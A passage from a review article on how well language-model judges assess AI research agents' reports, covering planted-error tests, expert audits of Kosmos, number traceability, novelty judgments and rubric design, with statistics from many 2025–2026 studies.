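Accuracy rose in every case. GPT-5.4's gain on reports depended on the rubric, but its gain on research logs did not. When it judged single steps instead of whole logs, its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7% with a rubric and from 22.9% to 56.4% without one.

Some of the gain may come from fewer ties, since guessing without ties would yield 50%. With about 200 pairs, the 95% interval around GPT-5.4's 55.3% runs from roughly 48% to 62%. The test also gave the judge the altered passage directly. In ordinary use nobody knows where the error is, so the judge would have to score every passage and combine the results, and random variation in the other scores could hide the error's effect.

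Judging passage by passage also misses errors that depend on context. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected drift off topic better when they read the whole report, because each paragraph can look reasonable by itself. They also detected shallow reflection better when they read the whole research log. In shallow reflection, an agent summarises its results without identifying what is missing or changing its next search. Judging by passage was better for detecting missing evidence, poor writing and incomplete coverage, the last perhaps because the edit left a visibly thin passage.

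REFLECT covers models available by May 2026, and no later paper appears to have repeated the test with newer judges. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, from November, uses a similar design on agents that work with patient records, but its six judges are all open-weight models. It also includes harmless edits, which can show whether a judge reacts to the error or marks down any altered text.

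### What experts find in an agent's own work

Planted errors have known answers, but they may differ from the errors agents make on their own. One of the most detailed expert checks concerns Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific. Kosmos takes a research goal and a dataset, analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites code or literature. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) drew 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The counts below are the only ones that match the percentages they published.

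| Type of statement | How the scientists checked it | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data themselves | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Searched published research | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Decided whether it followed from the report's results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation was by far the weakest type of statement. The sample included only 19 interpretation statements, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 36% to 77%. Still, if the statements were independent, a gap this large between interpretation and the other types would be unlikely by chance. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable even when they are not.

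The literature figure measures whether the scientists judged a statement to be true, not whether its cited source supported it. The scientists didn't see the cited papers and were told not to follow the report's links. They could also accept a statement if part of it was supported and the rest was ambiguous.

The published examples show what a judge would need to catch these errors. Kosmos reported a strong negative correlation between two substances in the brains of one group of mice. A scientist who repeated the analysis found that the system had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was not significant. No judge could have discovered this from the report alone. In a literature error, Kosmos claimed that the molecule carnosine has a specialised role at the cell membrane. The scientist rejected this partly because carnosine dissolves in water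 and also protects molecules elsewhere.

A judge with some knowledge of biology could have found one interpretation error from the report alone. The proportion of certain fats in mouse brains was 0.310 in cooled animals and 0.300 in warm ones, with untreated animals in between. Kosmos concluded that the difference pointed to a mechanism for adapting to cold. The scientist thought the difference might be too small to matter and noted that the untreated animals' middle value counted against the explanation.

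Mitchener and colleagues describe the graders as independent, but the paper credits ten co-authors with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output and doesn't specify whether any of them graded the 102 statements. The paper also reports no comparison with an automated judge on the same statements, so the audit shows which errors a judge would have to find, but not how many it would miss.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently checked three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology. For each, they compared the proposed genes with thousands of random genes or gene sets from the same data. Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The correlation was weak and negative across only four cell lines, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. A claim about another gene, CDO1,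 was well supported, since fewer than 1% of random genes did as well. The third hypothesis, a 12-gene predictor of prostate cancer recurrence, had mixed results. Nusrat and Nusrat warn that fluent explanations can make weak evidence look convincing, which is a danger for a judge that sees only the explanation.

### Judges with access to the underlying work

A judge could catch more of these errors if it had the agent's code, data and logs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Into the Unknown*, with nine agents and 15 open research problems. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, set the directions and the conditions that a good paper had to meet. GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the agents' files, then judged each paper against those conditions. It found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check and that none met every condition. One paper reported 400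 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

This kind of check is often impossible. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

Even with the files, judges make mistakes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files by hand. Of 211 reported results, 158 came from the correct source, 47 came from the wrong experiment or measurement, and 6 had no source in the files. For instance, one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Two annotators labelled 48 numbers from the sample and agreed closely on whether each was traceable (kappa = 0.96).

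Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and evidence excerpts as the annotators. It rejected all six numbers that had no source but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. It therefore missed 40% of the most common kind of error, even though it agreed with the human labels on about 87% of the results overall (kappa 0.64). Simply searching the files for each number did much worse, accepting at least 87% of the unsupported numbers.

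Current models can do better on some narrow questions about sources. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper closely matched a research question. When the systems that made the claims rechecked them, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

The choice of judge also changes the verdict on a whole paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 assess 30 of the papers with the same rubric as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and they gave opposite verdicts on 8. Both were highly consistent when they repeated an assessment, so rerunning either one would have exposed few of these disagreements. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so bias towards its own developer doesn't seem to explain why GPT-6 Astra favoured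 them. The test compares the judges only with each other, so it can't show which was right about the 8 papers.

### Experts miss errors too

Human labels are a good standard only if people find the errors. In the DeepFact study, specialists with PhD-level expertise checked 40 claims per report on questions from their own fields. The researchers already knew the right answers for 143 of the claims, including 120 that they had altered to make them wrong. The specialists got only 60.8% of these 143 right, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

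If claims are scored only as supported or unsupported, marking all 143 unsupported would have been 84% accurate. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and since only 23 of the claims were correct, they must have accepted at least 33 planted errors. A perfect judge would have agreed with them on only 61% of these claims. Low agreement with unaided experts is therefore weak evidence that a judge is wrong about facts.

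The specialists became much more accurate, reaching 90.9%, over three further rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. In the first of these rounds, they corrected 32 mistakes after seeing an agent's correct verdict and were misled by a wrong one only 4 times. Some of the later improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. Experts in an audit could use such evidence and still judge independently by recording their own verdicts first.

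Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also built an automated checker that reads the whole report, searches the web and asks detailed questions about each document it finds. With GPT-5, it matched the final labels on 87.2% of 621 claims. Four older fact-checkers, most of which compare claims with short search excerpts, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%, no better than marking every claim as supported. This comparison may overstate the new checker's accuracy, because in two of the three review rounds the experts had revised the labels after reading its arguments. But it also matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the original labels on two older datasets, so the revisions can't explain all of its success.

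Such checking is expensive. With GPT-4.1, the checker was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230, compared with 13 cents per report for Du and colleagues' judge. Checking ten related claims at a time reduced the cost to 21 cents per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. The same report would still cost about $42 to check, far too much for use in training.

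## Can judges tell whether a research idea is new?

A checker may need only one good source to confirm a fact, but confirming that an idea is new means showing that no earlier source contains it. A judge that reads only the report can tell whether an idea goes beyond what the report describes, but not whether someone has already published it.

A judge's novelty score also depends on which earlier papers the idea is compared with. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had a judge score machine-written research proposals by how hard it would be to derive their central idea from earlier papers. Proposals from the coding agent Claude Code averaged 68 out of 100 when compared with papers from all fields, but 17 when compared with papers from their own field. Including other fields should not raise the score, because an idea that is easy to derive from one field's papers is just as easy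 to derive from a collection that includes them. The search may have found less relevant papers when it covered every field.

An idea can also be unpublished but obvious. Specialists give little credit for applying a known method to the next dataset, but that standard is hard to put into instructions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) told their judges to count a non-trivial combination of known methods as novel, but not a haphazard one. Only someone who knows the methods can tell whether a combination is non-trivial or haphazard.

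New wording can also be mistaken for new substance. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions from published papers with questions that language models wrote from the same background papers. Experts often described the generated questions as small variations on the background papers. Yet on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the generated questions were further from those papers than the published questions were. A program that treated this distance as novelty would have wrongly ranked the generated questions above the published ones.

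Nearly all the evidence on novelty comes from short ideas, research questions and proposals. A whole report is harder to grade because the judge must first find any new ideas among pages of summary. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in long research proposals. Its method splits a proposal into separate ideas, scores each idea's distance from retrieved papers, and averages the scores. But a proposal with one highly original idea and four ordinary ones may then score the same as a proposal with five slightly unusual ones.

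### Scientists' ratings of generated hypotheses

The largest comparison is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had a model extract the research puzzle behind each one, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. An author of each preprint then rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to adopt each one. This produced 25,139 sets of ratings. Novelty meant how much a hypothesis added to the puzzle and background given to the model, so the raters didn't have to search the literature.

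Three judges from 2025 used the same rubric and scale. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a web-searching OpenAI research agent based on o4-mini. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any criterion. The judges' ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists often gave very high or very low ones. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

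Bunching makes ties more likely, although it doesn't lower a correlation by itself. Bao and colleagues tested this format on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one more novel than the other. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the scientist.

| Judge | Preference inferred from separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research agent | 43% | 61% |
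| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

When the judges scored each hypothesis separately, their results look worse than chance, probably because ties count as errors, as they did in REFLECT. When they compared two hypotheses directly, they could not give ties, and all three scored above 50%. With 5,000 pairs, even 53% is distinguishable from chance. However, the judges' verdicts changed considerably when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

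For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two conference reviewers agree 61% of the time on which of two papers deserves the higher score. The research agent equalled that rate on novelty, but the 61% figure is for overall ratings of whole papers. Only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so nobody knows how often two scientists would have agreed about its novelty.

The scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel and more likely to be true. The judges hadn't seen the scientists' own hypotheses, which explains some of the disagreement in this study. Showing the judges these hypotheses improved agreement in most settings, though it made the research agent less accurate on novelty.

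### Published questions against generated ones

Sinhahajari and colleagues found more direct conflict between judges and experts. They gave GPT-5.5 the background papers behind a published computer-science paper and had it write five research questions. Two experts and two judges then decided whether the published paper's question or the best generated one was less obvious. The experts didn't know where the questions came from. This table gives the verdicts on 50 cases.

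| Rater | Preferred the published question | Preferred the generated question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, and the two judges agreed with each other in 52%. An expert and a judge agreed in only 22% to 40% of cases.

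The design accounts for part of the judges' preference. The best generated question is the one the judge scored highest, so five generated questions compete against one published question. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would put a generated question first 83% of the time, and Gemini did so 82% of the time. Gemini wasn't scoring at random, since questions by a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, beat the published one in only 40% of cases across the full benchmark. But its rate with GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it scores a typical GPT-5.5 question higher than a published one. The experts' preference is harder to attribute to the design, which gives published questions no advantage.

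The experts also agreed less about individual questions than the raw percentages suggest. Both usually preferred the published question, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be calculated from the reported percentages. It is about 0.21 between the two experts, 0.09 between the two judges, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the four pairs of an expert and a judge. The judges' verdicts on individual cases were therefore almost unrelated to the experts', but even the experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. All these values are rough because there were only 50 cases.

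A second test used broader questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written under a revised prompt. The experts still preferred the published question, in 62% and 56% of cases. The Gemini judge preferred the generated question in 50% of cases and the published one in 22%, while the DeepSeek judge was almost evenly split. Experts agreed with the judges 30% to 40% of the time and with each other 54% of the time.

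The experts had complained that many generated questions were narrow, so Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges which question was less tied to its background papers. In the first set of 50 cases, the judges chose the published question 82% and 90% of the time. Their choices matched the first expert's preferences in 72% to 76% of cases and the second's in 46% to 50%. Always choosing the published question would have matched the experts more often, in 78% and 56% of cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness is an important part of what experts mean by obvious. They may be right, but the test shows only that judges can recognise generated questions as narrower on the whole, not that they can tell which ones an expert would find obvious.

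The published questions were also unusually strong, since they came from the most-cited tenth of recent papers in each subfield. The experts' preference for them doesn't mean they would favour an average researcher's question over a generated one.

### How much the prompt matters

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdicts stay stable when its prompt changes. They labeled ideas using public reviews of ICLR 2026 conference submissions. The novel group contained 154 ideas that most reviewers had praised as original and none had disputed. The other group contained 145 ideas whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. The judges saw abstracts without experimental results.

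Six judges from OpenAI and Anthropic assessed these ideas one at a time, and their macro-F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. The test was fairly easy because the novel ideas all came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area, and the others from rejected papers in the bottom tenth. A judge could have done well by recognising good research in general, without assessing novelty.

A second set paired the 154 novel ideas with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written given only the name of a research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the human idea was always more novel. A computer-science professor checked 30 of these pairs blind and chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs the best judge had gotten wrong.

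One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. Deleting the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 154 human–generated pairs by 52.6 points, to below 50%. The judge changed its verdict on 86 pairs, with a net loss of 81 correct verdicts, so almost every change went against the human idea. Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions. Mistaken labels can't explain the instability, because both prompts used the same pairs.

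GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points after the same deletion on pairs of human ideas, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the more stable one, but it was the less stable one on generated ideas.

Another change removed the prompt's warning against trivial combinations of known methods. This made little difference to most judges' accuracy on pairs of human ideas, but lowered the accuracy of all six on pairs that included a generated idea. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that models often produce such combinations, which a judge may mistake for original ideas unless the prompt warns about them.

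The prompt can also affect comparisons between whole systems. When the judges compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of verdicts on average and shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A reported gain in novelty may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the system.

### Studies with better agreement

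Other studies report that automated judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Liu and colleagues had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems, and the experts' scores correlated at 0.56. The three best automated judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

If a third expert agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other, the third expert's correlation with their average would be

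$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}=\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{0.78}}\approx 0.63$$

The judges come close to this figure, and with only 50 proposals the difference could easily be due to chance. But the published correlations are averages over seven criteria, including clarity and soundness. Judges could reach these averages while doing poorly on novelty, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well they judge it.

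*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured novelty separately in a smaller test. Three doctoral students rated 20 generated ideas about language processing. For each idea, the students and the judge received the eight papers a model had used to generate it, plus five recent papers from a web search. The judge's Spearman correlation with the students' average was 0.68 for novelty relative to the eight papers, 0.50 for novelty relative to the wider literature, and 0.31 for quality. With only 20 ideas, the 95% intervals for the two novelty correlations are wide, roughly 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 respectively. The judge agreed with the students on novelty to some extent, but the sample is too small to show that one kind of novelty is easier to judge than the other.

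In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) studied a method that solves a research problem by drawing on a structurally similar problem from another field. Their judge scored novelty using relevant literature, and they report that it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. It rated 50% to 69% of the analogy-based solutions as novel, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 22% to 38% for the strongest alternative method. People who compared pairs of solutions also found the analogy-based one more novel 78% of the time. The judge and the people therefore agreed at the system level about which method was better, but this doesn't show that they agreed about individual solutions.

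### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast between the studies comes from how they report agreement. If two sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a pairwise agreement of

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The highest correlation that any judge reached in Bao and colleagues' study, 0.35, therefore corresponds to agreement on 61% of pairs. For the two studies that report correlations, the table gives pairwise agreement estimated with this formula, using Spearman's ρ in place of $r$.

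| Study | Ideas compared | Human standard | Result for the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Generated | One scientist per idea | 53% to 61% of pairs in direct comparison |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Published against generated | Two experts, taken separately | 22% to 40% of cases, with ties as a third verdict |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Human, and human against generated | Reviewers' comments, or an assumed order | Changes of up to 53 points with the prompt |
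| Liu and colleagues | Generated | Average of two experts | 0.51 to 0.59 over seven criteria, or about 67% to 70% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Generated | Average of three doctoral students | 0.68 and 0.50, or about 74% and 67% of pairs |
| Shen and colleagues | Generated | Human annotators | Similar to agreement between annotators |

Part of the remaining gap depends on whether a judge is compared with one expert or with the average of several. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with each expert's at 0.35. If two experts correlate with each other at 0.56, the judge would correlate with their average at about 0.40. With three experts who correlate with each other at only 0.30, that figure would be 0.48. Averaging raises the correlation most when experts disagree most, and they may well disagree most about novelty.

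Mixing human and generated ideas is another likely cause. Only the studies by Sinhahajari and Sternlicht did this, and their judges disagreed most sharply with experts or were least stable. In LitReview Arena, too, judges and experts disagreed mostly about the human drafts. But Bao and colleagues found weak agreement on generated ideas alone, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation.

Neither scoring ideas separately nor comparing them directly is consistently better. Direct comparison helped the judges in Bao and colleagues' study, but it made Sinhahajari's judges agree less with the experts. Both judges put a GPT-5.5 question above the published one in 27% of cases when they scored the questions separately, and in 49% when they saw them side by side. Direct comparison also doesn't always remove ties. Sternlicht and colleagues ran each comparison three times in each order and recorded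 a tie if the two ideas won equally often. Depending on the prompt and other settings, Claude Opus 4.6 tied on up to 35% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on more than half. Counting those ties as errors rather than as half right can change which judge scores best.

Access to literature seems to help some judges more than others. The judges in the studies by Wang and Shen had it, but Bao's research agent could search the web and still agreed only weakly with the scientists. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five related abstracts, which raised accuracy by up to 16 points for some judges but did little or nothing for others. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited searches, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on single ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts.

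Retrieved papers can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In one of Sternlicht's cases, the judge correctly rated an idea as novel because it combined two concepts in a new way. After retrieval turned up a separate paper on each concept, the judge rejected the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another case, the judge first identified an unoriginal idea as a mixture of known components, but reversed its verdict when none of the retrieved papers contained the whole mixture.

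In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the people and the judge read the same 13 papers and could judge whether the idea differed from those. This narrower question makes agreement easier, but they could all wrongly call an idea new if it appeared in another paper. Someone who asks a deep-research agent for new research directions needs to know whether the field has already tried them. That takes an expert who can draw on the wider literature, like the professor in Sternlicht's study, who cited earlier work where relevant and spent about ten minutes on each pair of abstracts.

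## What brings a judge closer to the experts?

Most ways of improving a judge give it more of what the experts know. As noted earlier, a reference report raised RACE's pairwise agreement by almost five points, and reading single passages helped judges notice planted errors. Other methods use experts more directly, by having them write requirements and criteria or by showing the judge their verdicts. Measured agreement usually rises, though some of the gain comes from how researchers measure it.

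### Expert guidance for each question

*DEER* has 50 research questions, and its judge marks every report on the same 101 rubric items, such as whether the introduction explains the topic's significance. These items are too general to specify what a report on a particular question must contain, so an expert in the field wrote a list of required content for each question, and a second expert checked it. One question asks when value iteration, an algorithm for planning a series of decisions, converges on the best plan. One of the twelve entries on its list requires the report to include a case where the usual convergence fails, for example because future rewards are not discounted. Without that entry, a judge could easily accept a fluent report that never mentions such a case.

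The developers tested the guidance on the 45 reports that two experts had each scored, at an average of an hour and a half per report. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged the same reports in four versions, each adding one component to the last. The first three columns compare the judges with the average of the two experts, and the last two compare the judges with one another.

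| Version | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise agreement | Alpha among judges | Spearman among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| With five dimensions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| With detailed rubric | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| With expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.74 | 79% | | |

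Adding scoring dimensions raised pairwise agreement with the experts by nine points but hardly changed the correlations. Ties probably explain this. A judge that gives only one overall score will often score two reports the same, which counts as a disagreement unless the experts tie too. Averaging several scores breaks most ties without necessarily making the judge better at recognising quality.

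Dimensions and rubric items also made the judges less consistent with one another, and alpha fell from 0.46 to about 0.33. The dimensions left the judges' rankings as similar as before, so the dimensions probably changed mainly how high each judge scored. The rubric items also made the rankings differ more. A longer list of criteria gives judges more to interpret, and without knowledge of the subject they interpret them differently. Guidance reversed both effects and raised alpha to 0.55.

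The gain from guidance is large but is based on few reports. With only three reports on each question, the correlations are coarse. There are 45 pairs of reports in all, so the rise from 76% to 84% means each judge ordered three or four more pairs correctly on average. All five judges read the same reports, so averaging over them doesn't enlarge the sample.

A further test removed one component at a time from the full version. Pairwise agreement fell to 76% without either the guidance or the rubric items, so guidance by itself was no better than the five dimensions by themselves. The guidance and rubric items may work together because the judge's instructions require it to apply the guidance to each item and forbid a high score when a requirement is unmet. Removing the descriptions of what each range of scores means also lowered agreement, to 80%, and using a five-point scale lowered it to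 81%.

The judges' 84% is higher than the experts' 79%, but the judges were compared with the average of the two experts, which is easier to match than a single expert. If the correlation of 0.81 between the two experts is typical, a third expert would correlate with their average at about 0.85. The five judges averaged 0.73, and the best, GPT-5.2, reached 0.81.

Guidance suits a benchmark with 50 fixed questions, but writing and checking a new list for each of the thousands of questions used in training would be much harder.

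### Who writes the criteria, and how

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write every criterion from scratch, because reviewers who only correct a model's draft may be anchored by it. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria for 101 questions. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second worked with the first to revise them, and a third made final changes. Each criterion has a weight, from −5 for serious faults to 5 for essential content.

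The "experts" here have a strong science or engineering background and are skilled at designing tasks. They worked on topics they knew but didn't necessarily specialize in, so agreement with their marks is closer to agreement with Hwang and colleagues' near-experts than with the specialists in that study.

Sharma and colleagues compared three judges' marks with those of nine annotators on 303 reports by three agents. They also varied the wording of the criteria. The table shows macro-F1 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro judge, with the range across the three agents.

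| Criteria | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.52–0.54 | 0.70–0.73 |
| With short examples | 0.56–0.57 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 0.37–0.42 | 0.51–0.56 |

Including examples in the criteria helped a little, by one to four points. A criterion about regulation might name two laws that would satisfy it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites similar findings from essay scoring and instruction following, where giving examples and judging each criterion in a separate call tended to help, but more complex rubrics hurt.

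Having a model expand the criteria with qualifiers and further examples lowered agreement far more than short examples raised it. On the rewritten criteria, the judge did little better than one that assigned labels at random in the right proportions, which would have a macro-F1 of 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. Sharma and colleagues suspect that rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If the annotators used the original wording, a judge could apply the new wording correctly and still disagree with them.

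In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying rubrics without any human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with humans.

### Two grades or three

Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" raised macro-F1 from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76 across all three judges. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. The three agents rank in the same order with or without partial credit, with Google's first and Perplexity's last.

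But much of the increase comes from easier guessing, since random marking would also gain 17 points from the merger, nearly as much as the judges did. Measured as a share of the distance from random to perfect marking, the judges improved from about 29–35% to 43–52%, a real gain but smaller than the raw scores suggest. As in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the gain comes from removing a distinction rather than from judges making it more accurately.

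How three grades are merged into two also matters, especially for criteria that describe errors. Suppose a report meets a criterion worth 5 points, misses one worth 3 and partly commits an error worth −4. With three grades, the partial error deducts half of its 4 points, so the report earns 3 of the 8 available points. Sharma and colleagues' two-grade version treats the partial error as no error, so the report earns 5.

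The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* uses the opposite rule for errors. Its developers dropped the middle grade because agreement on it was low, even among strong judge models, which could have made the reward unstable. Partly meeting a desirable criterion earns nothing, but partly committing an error incurs the full penalty. The same report would earn only 5 − 4 = 1 point. This rule stops an agent from collecting points for half-finished work, but it gives no credit for improving from no analysis to a partial one.

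Judges can be too strict or too lenient when a criterion is only partly met. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with three experts on each of 100 samples. When the experts considered a criterion unmet, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as satisfied, while people marked 47% of the same set as satisfied. A rubric with only two grades therefore still needs to specify how much fulfilment counts as meeting a criterion.

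### Dropping disputed criteria

If judges disagree about whether a report meets a criterion, the criterion may be too vague to use. *CalibratedRubric* uses agreement among judges to estimate how reliably they can apply each criterion, and drops criteria that score below a threshold. On a set with human labels, this raised kappa between judges and people from 0.60 to 0.74. The method needs no human labels to choose the criteria, but it needs at least three judges, and the remaining rubric covers less of what makes a report good.

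*FinResearchBench II* (2026) keeps only criteria on which three judges are unanimous. To check this rule, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each marked 4,052 combinations of a criterion and a report. The judges disagreed on 616 of these combinations, and the analysts disagreed with one another on 371 (60%) of those 616. The analysts' average pairwise agreement across all the combinations was 81%. If all marks were yes or no, this implies that the analysts disagreed on only about 23% of the combinations on which the judges were unanimous. Disagreement among judges is a useful warning that a criterion is unclear.

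On the other 245 disputed items, the analysts all agreed. The criterion was clear enough for them, so at least one judge had made a mistake. Dropping such criteria raises the agreement rate by removing the questions that judges find difficult, which may be the ones that require expertise.

Unanimous judges can also share a bias, and filtering by consensus can't correct it. In *CalibratedRubric*, a criterion's estimated reliability correlated at only 0.13 with agreement on the human-labelled set. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on answers to questions about culture. On task quality, judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other, but on two more subjective criteria the figures were only 58% and 66%.

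### Showing the judge expert verdicts

LitJudge, the calibrated judge in *LitReview Arena*, learns from examples in its prompt and needs no further training. For each pair of literature reviews, a program retrieves up to three earlier comparisons with a similar structure and three on similar topics. Each example contains both drafts and the experts' verdicts on them. To find similar structures, the program reduces each draft to its headings and opening sentences, maps how the paragraphs connect, and compares the maps.

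The prompt also includes three research gaps from human-written reviews, to show the judge what a useful suggestion looks like. The program chooses gaps that are relevant but different from one another, so that the same fashionable suggestion doesn't appear three times.

The table shows how closely the judge's ranking of the ten entries (nine AI systems and the human drafts) matched the experts' ranking. In the control, the same model received the same number of examples, chosen at random.

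| Question | Plain judge | Random examples | LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Claim support | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Overall utility | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Random examples alone provided about half the gain on overall utility and three-quarters of the gain on research suggestions. One likely reason is that most of the original disagreement was about the human drafts, which the plain judge ranked far lower than the experts did. Almost any set of expert verdicts would show the judge that experts often prefer human drafts.

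The judge could learn this by recognising and preferring human writing, without getting better at assessing research. The examples of research gaps add to this risk because they all come from human reviews, so a human draft is more likely to resemble them. Testing LitJudge on pairs of strong and weak human drafts would show whether it responds to quality or to authorship.

The correlation of 0.79 doesn't show that the judge ranked the human drafts first. A judge that ranked them sixth but agreed with the experts about every AI system would have a correlation of 0.82. The results with stronger models are more convincing. Calibration raised the correlation on overall utility from 0.77 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.81 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the experts ranked the human drafts first, GPT-5.4 must have ranked them third or higher, and Claude first or second. But Llama 4 Maverick improved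 only from 0.64 to 0.67. The uncalibrated Claude judge did slightly better than the calibrated Qwen judge, so changing the model helped as much as adding the examples.

*LitReview Arena* used the same 500 comparisons for calibration and evaluation. An example retrieved for its similar topic might therefore include a draft the judge is about to assess and an expert's opinion of it. A separate test held out a fifth of the AI subfields, and *LitReview Arena* describes the transfer to them as robust. This test addresses the overlap in topics, but if the drafts came from the same ten sources, the judge could still have learned to recognise those sources' styles. In the small biology study, LitJudge's correlation on overall utility was 0.88, compared with 0.59 for the plain judge.

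These correlations all describe rankings of whole systems. *LitReview Arena* calls LitJudge's alignment comparable to the consistency among experts, but it measures that consistency as agreement on single comparisons, so the two figures can't be compared. The correlations don't show how often LitJudge picks the draft an expert would pick, which is what matters in training.

### Learning to write rubrics from preferences

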